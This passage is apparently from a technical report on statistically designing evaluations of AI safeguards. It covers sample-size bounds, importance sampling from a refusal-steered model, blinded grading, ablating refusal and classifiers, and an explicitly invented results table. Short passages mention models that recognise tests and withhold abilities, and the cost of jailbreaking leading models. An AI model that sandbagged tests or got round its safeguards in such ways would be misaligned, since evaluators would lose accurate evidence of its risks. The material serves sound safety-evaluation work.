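where α is the accepted chance of error. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the bound is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials support a limit of 1%. Some common methods fail in this case. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, gives an interval from 0 to 0 when there are no failures to resample.

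If 20 routes are independent and each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 64%. Dividing α by 20 keeps that chance at or below 5%, but the formula then requires about 600 clean trials per route, or 12,000 in all.

An evaluator needs only 300 trials per route if the only result they will ever report is that all 20 routes passed. That report is false if any route has a failure rate above 1%, and such a route has at most a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials. The evaluator needs the larger number of trials to report which routes passed when others failed.

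A plan that allows no failures will often reject a good system. A route with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 600 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 820 trials per route for the same joint confidence. The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials until the result looks acceptable raises the chance of error.

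The 95% level is also only a convention. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required evidence from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. Release would then require 915 clean trials on a single route.

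Rarer harms are much more expensive to test. A limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials on one route. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, in which they draw answers from a version of the model that they have steered away from refusal, then correct for the steering:

estimated harm rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here *p(x)* is the intact model's probability of writing answer *x*, *q(x)* is the steered model's, and *h(x)* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each was 100 times less likely in the intact model, the estimate is 50 × 0.01 / 500, or 0.1%. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, so the evaluator still needs many prompts.

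#### Similar prompts and adaptive adversaries

The formulas assume independent trials, but test writers often produce ten variants of one idea. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others, so they add less information than ten unrelated prompts. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 600 prompts are worth about 316 independent ones, and the evaluator needs 1,140 to make up the difference. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends also reporting a model of the correlation itself.

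Translation can create the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a mathematics test of 250 problems, each given in ten languages. Accounting for the repetition raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

The calculation fails for an adaptive adversary, who chooses each prompt based on the last answer and can reuse any prompt that works. The harm rate may then jump from under 1% to nearly 100%, and testing any number of fixed prompts would not have bounded it. Kaur therefore counts a whole attack campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial starts over with a different tester, who doesn't see the first tester's notes.

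The value of a failed campaign as evidence depends on how well such campaigns distinguish weak systems from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks a weak system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is weak by nine, since 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If the campaign instead breaks acceptable systems 85% of the time, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. Five such failures together are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

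#### Blinded scoring

Graders who know the safeguards were off may find harm because they expect it. The evaluator should remove the labels from the answers and shuffle all conditions together before grading. Garbled text can still reveal an ablated model, so graders should score coherence separately from harm. When Angell and colleagues measured how often models flattered users or made things up, they counted an answer only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the trait.

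The grader can be a language model, which costs less, or a person who knows the field, who is better at judging whether an answer would work. Even small grading error rates matter when the limit is 1%. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag about six of 600 answers from a perfectly safe system, so people should check every flagged answer. A grader that misses a fifth of harmful answers raises the required number of clean trials from 600 to 750. The evaluator can detect both kinds of error by mixing in answers already known to be safe or harmful, without telling the grader which they are.

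### Removing the whole mechanism

The evaluator then removes the whole mechanism and repeats the test on every route. This is a positive control, a case in which a working test should find harm. Kaur notes that developers routinely build reference models with the relevant capability but almost never report how often their tests elicit harmful output from these models.

The unprotected system can be a helpful-only model, which is more likely to lack the whole mechanism, or an ablated model, which is easier to compare with the original. Using both, as in the earlier example, helps expose an incomplete ablation.

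If the harm rate stays low on a route, three checks help the evaluator to choose between the explanations described earlier:

- If the removal took effect, logs show no calls to a disabled classifier, activations and next-token scores have changed, and refusals have nearly disappeared.
- Harmless tasks in the same language and format, and of similar difficulty, reveal damage to the model better than a general benchmark in English.
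- An expert can read a sample of the answers to see whether the prompts were too vague.

A model that recognises tests and withholds its abilities could also invalidate the control. A reference model that performs at full ability would then make the test look more sensitive than it is for the model being evaluated.

### Removing parts and combinations

The evaluator removes one part at a time on each route where the unprotected system produces harm. The parts can be complete safeguards, such as refusal and an input classifier, or components inside one safeguard, such as groups of attention heads. Removing a complete safeguard mimics the failures a developer is most likely to face, such as a classifier that stops running. Removing internal components can reveal that several safeguards depend on the same signal, but the evaluator has to find those components first.

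Every removal inside the model needs a comparison with removing random components of the same number and size from the same layers. With 19 random sets, a part that has no special role has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of them. If removing the random sets raises harm about as much as removing the chosen part, the experiment has measured the general effect of damaging the model. The evaluator can save trials by running these controls only for parts whose removal seemed to have an effect.

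Some safeguards, such as account bans, work over days rather than within one exchange. Clymer and colleagues test bans separately. In their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main result.

#### Reducing the number of trials

Six parts give 6 single removals and 15 pairs. With the intact system and the fully unprotected one, that makes 23 conditions. At 600 trials on each of 20 routes, the total is

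23 × 20 × 600 = 276,000

Most of these trials are unnecessary. The intact system needs 600 per route because the claim is that harm is below 1%, but removing a part that matters will often raise the rate by tens of percentage points, which takes fewer trials to detect. Suppose the evaluator runs 50 trials for each removal and investigates any route with three or more harmful outputs. This rule flags the route 99.9% of the time if the true rate after the removal is 20%, and 89% of the time if it is 10%. If the true rate is 1%, the rule gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time.

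| Condition | Trials |
|---|---|
| Intact system: 20 routes × 600 | 12,000 |
| Whole mechanism off: 20 routes × 100 | 2,000 |
| Six single removals: 20 routes × 50 each | 6,000 |
| All 15 pairs on eight routes where no single removal mattered: 50 each | 6,000 |
| **Total** | **26,000** |

This is less than a tenth of the full design, but it can miss small effects. A route with no harmful output in 50 trials could still have a harmful-output rate of almost 6%, so the evaluator can't conclude from this test alone that the rate would stay below 1% without the part.

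Using the same prompts in every condition, as Miller recommends for comparisons between models, makes differences easier to detect. For components inside the model, conditional co-ablation can suggest which pairs to test. Another option is to keep one part at a time and remove the rest. This takes six conditions instead of 15 and shows which parts are enough alone, but it would miss two parts that work only together.

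### Routes held out from development

Developers may tune a safeguard to the routes they know about, so some of the test should be new to them. New prompts on known routes show whether the safeguard has only learned particular wordings. New routes are a harder test because they show whether protection extends to a language or type of question the developers never used. Clymer and colleagues keep both the requests and the method of generating them from the team that builds the safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes a record of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that they don't enter training data.

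The evaluator could hold out five of the 20 routes, chosen at random before development starts. If the other 15 have no failures and the five have a harm rate of 15%, the developer has tuned the safeguard too closely to the known routes. Once the developer has repaired a route after such a failure, that route is no longer held out, so the next test needs a different one.

### An invented table of results

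Suppose a system has three parts: refusal, an input classifier and an output classifier. The failure rate on each route must be no more than 1%. With four routes, showing this at 95% joint confidence requires about 440 trials on each route with no failures. The results below are invented.

| Route | All on (440 trials) | All off (100) | Refusal off (50) | Input classifier off (50) | Output classifier off (50) |
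|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, English text | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware, Swahili text | 0% | 82% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware, text in an image | 35% | 88% | 50% | 36% | 62% |
| Pathogens, English text | 0% | 0% | Not run | Not run | Not run |

The mechanism covers English malware requests. The clean result puts the harm rate below 1%, and the 90% with everything off shows that the model could have helped without the mechanism. The three zeros to the right show that no single part is responsible for most of the protection. The evaluator then removes parts in pairs on this route to find out whether one part alone would be enough. The harm rate is 2% with only refusal left, 4% with only the input classifier and 22% with only the output classifier. The output classifier is clearly not enough alone. The 2% is one harmful answer in 50 trials, and 50 trials are too few to decide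 whether refusal alone would meet the limit.

Swahili malware requests are also covered, but almost entirely by refusal. Removing refusal raises the harm rate to 74%. The difference between that and the 82% with everything off could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the classifiers help in Swahili. The zeros in the classifier columns don't show that the classifiers work, because refusal was still on. The developer should treat any weakening of refusal on this route as an emergency.

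The safety mechanisms do not adequately cover malware requests in images, because the harm rate is 35% even with all of them on. Refusal and the output classifier each prevent some harm, since removing refusal raises the rate to 50% and removing the classifier raises it to 62%.

The input classifier makes no visible difference (36%), which is expected if it reads only text. Fixing this requires either better refusal or a classifier that can read images, and the evaluator then has to rerun the whole row.

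The pathogen row has no harmful output in either condition. With the whole mechanism off, the model stopped refusing, but an expert found its answers too inaccurate to use. The model therefore seems to lack the knowledge, so the low harm rate is not evidence that the mechanism works. The cells for removing single parts are empty because those tests would have added no information.

The published table should give counts as well as percentages, each labeled as referring to prompts or answers. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

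*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, also calls for the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts and separate results for each major version of the service. One model may have different safeguards on different platforms, so a single table may not describe them all.

### From the table to a safety case

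The AI Security Institute's principles set out five steps: state the requirements, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The route-by-route table belongs to the third step. It can also improve the plan for reassessment, because it shows which routes depend on a single part.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues breaks its main claim into smaller ones, and ablation is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

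| Claim in the safety case | What ablation can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only along the named pathway | Harm rates on other listed routes with safeguards off | Threat modelling and capability tests |
| The test requests represent what users would ask for | Nothing | Expert judgement and evidence from real use |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Which differences between them would matter | A comparison of the two systems |
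| The testers are at least as capable as the attackers | Nothing | Skilled, well-paid testers with no stake in the release |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Little, since a model might also recognise an ablation test | Monitoring and tests for deception |
| The developer can respond in time if safeguards suddenly fail | The harm rate without safeguards | A model of how fast attackers would make progress |
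| Safeguards stay effective after release | Which parts have no backup | Continued attacks, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and monitoring |

Whole-mechanism ablation is well suited to checking the claim about sudden failure. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a jailbreak that works on every request, and assume that the assistant would then behave as it does without safeguards. With their example settings, risk passes the limit three months later, so a developer who responds within one month is in time. An evaluator who underestimated the harm rate without safeguards, for instance because the ablation was incomplete, would overestimate that margin.

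Ablation shows what happens after a safeguard fails. It doesn't measure how hard it is to make the safeguard fail, so the adversarial tests are still needed. Refusal might provide all the protection on a route and still fail after ten minutes of attack. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends a continuous signal of risk during deployment, from repeated testing or a reward programme for jailbreaks.

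### Routes nobody listed

Like the pooled bounds, the table gives no upper bound on the harm from a route it leaves out. Evidence about missing routes has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the list of routes, such as open-ended attacks, incident reports or monitoring.

Such a source can give a rough measure of how complete the list is. Suppose analysts draw 1,000 independent cases at random from confirmed misuse and sort each into a listed route. If every case fits, then by the rule of three, probably no more than 0.3% of such misuse takes an unlisted route. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops related bounds for categories that never appear in a sample. These bounds apply to how common a route is, not how much damage it could do. They also don't cover undetected misuse or routes that open later,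 for example when the system gains a new tool.

### Evaluators without internal access

Outside evaluators can usually measure only the intact system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates by the research organisation FAR.AI of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Two broke for under $300, while testers found no universal jailbreak for the other two below an estimated $14,000. Gray Swan scores chemical and biological misuse separately, and gives Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of breaking within one attempt for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. Such results can show that a route is open or expensive to attack, but not which safeguard is responsible.

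A developer can let an evaluator run more of the check without handing over the model's weights. It could provide one access point for each condition, labelled only with a code, and let the evaluator send held-out prompts to all of them. The codes also keep the graders blinded. The evaluator can include ordinary tasks to check for damage, and ask for one condition twice under different codes to see how much results vary by chance. The developer would still have to prove that each access point ran the condition it was supposed to, perhaps by letting an auditor inspect the configuration and logs.

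If the developer refuses, the evaluator can still report a low harm rate on a route, but has no basis for saying that the mechanism covers that route.
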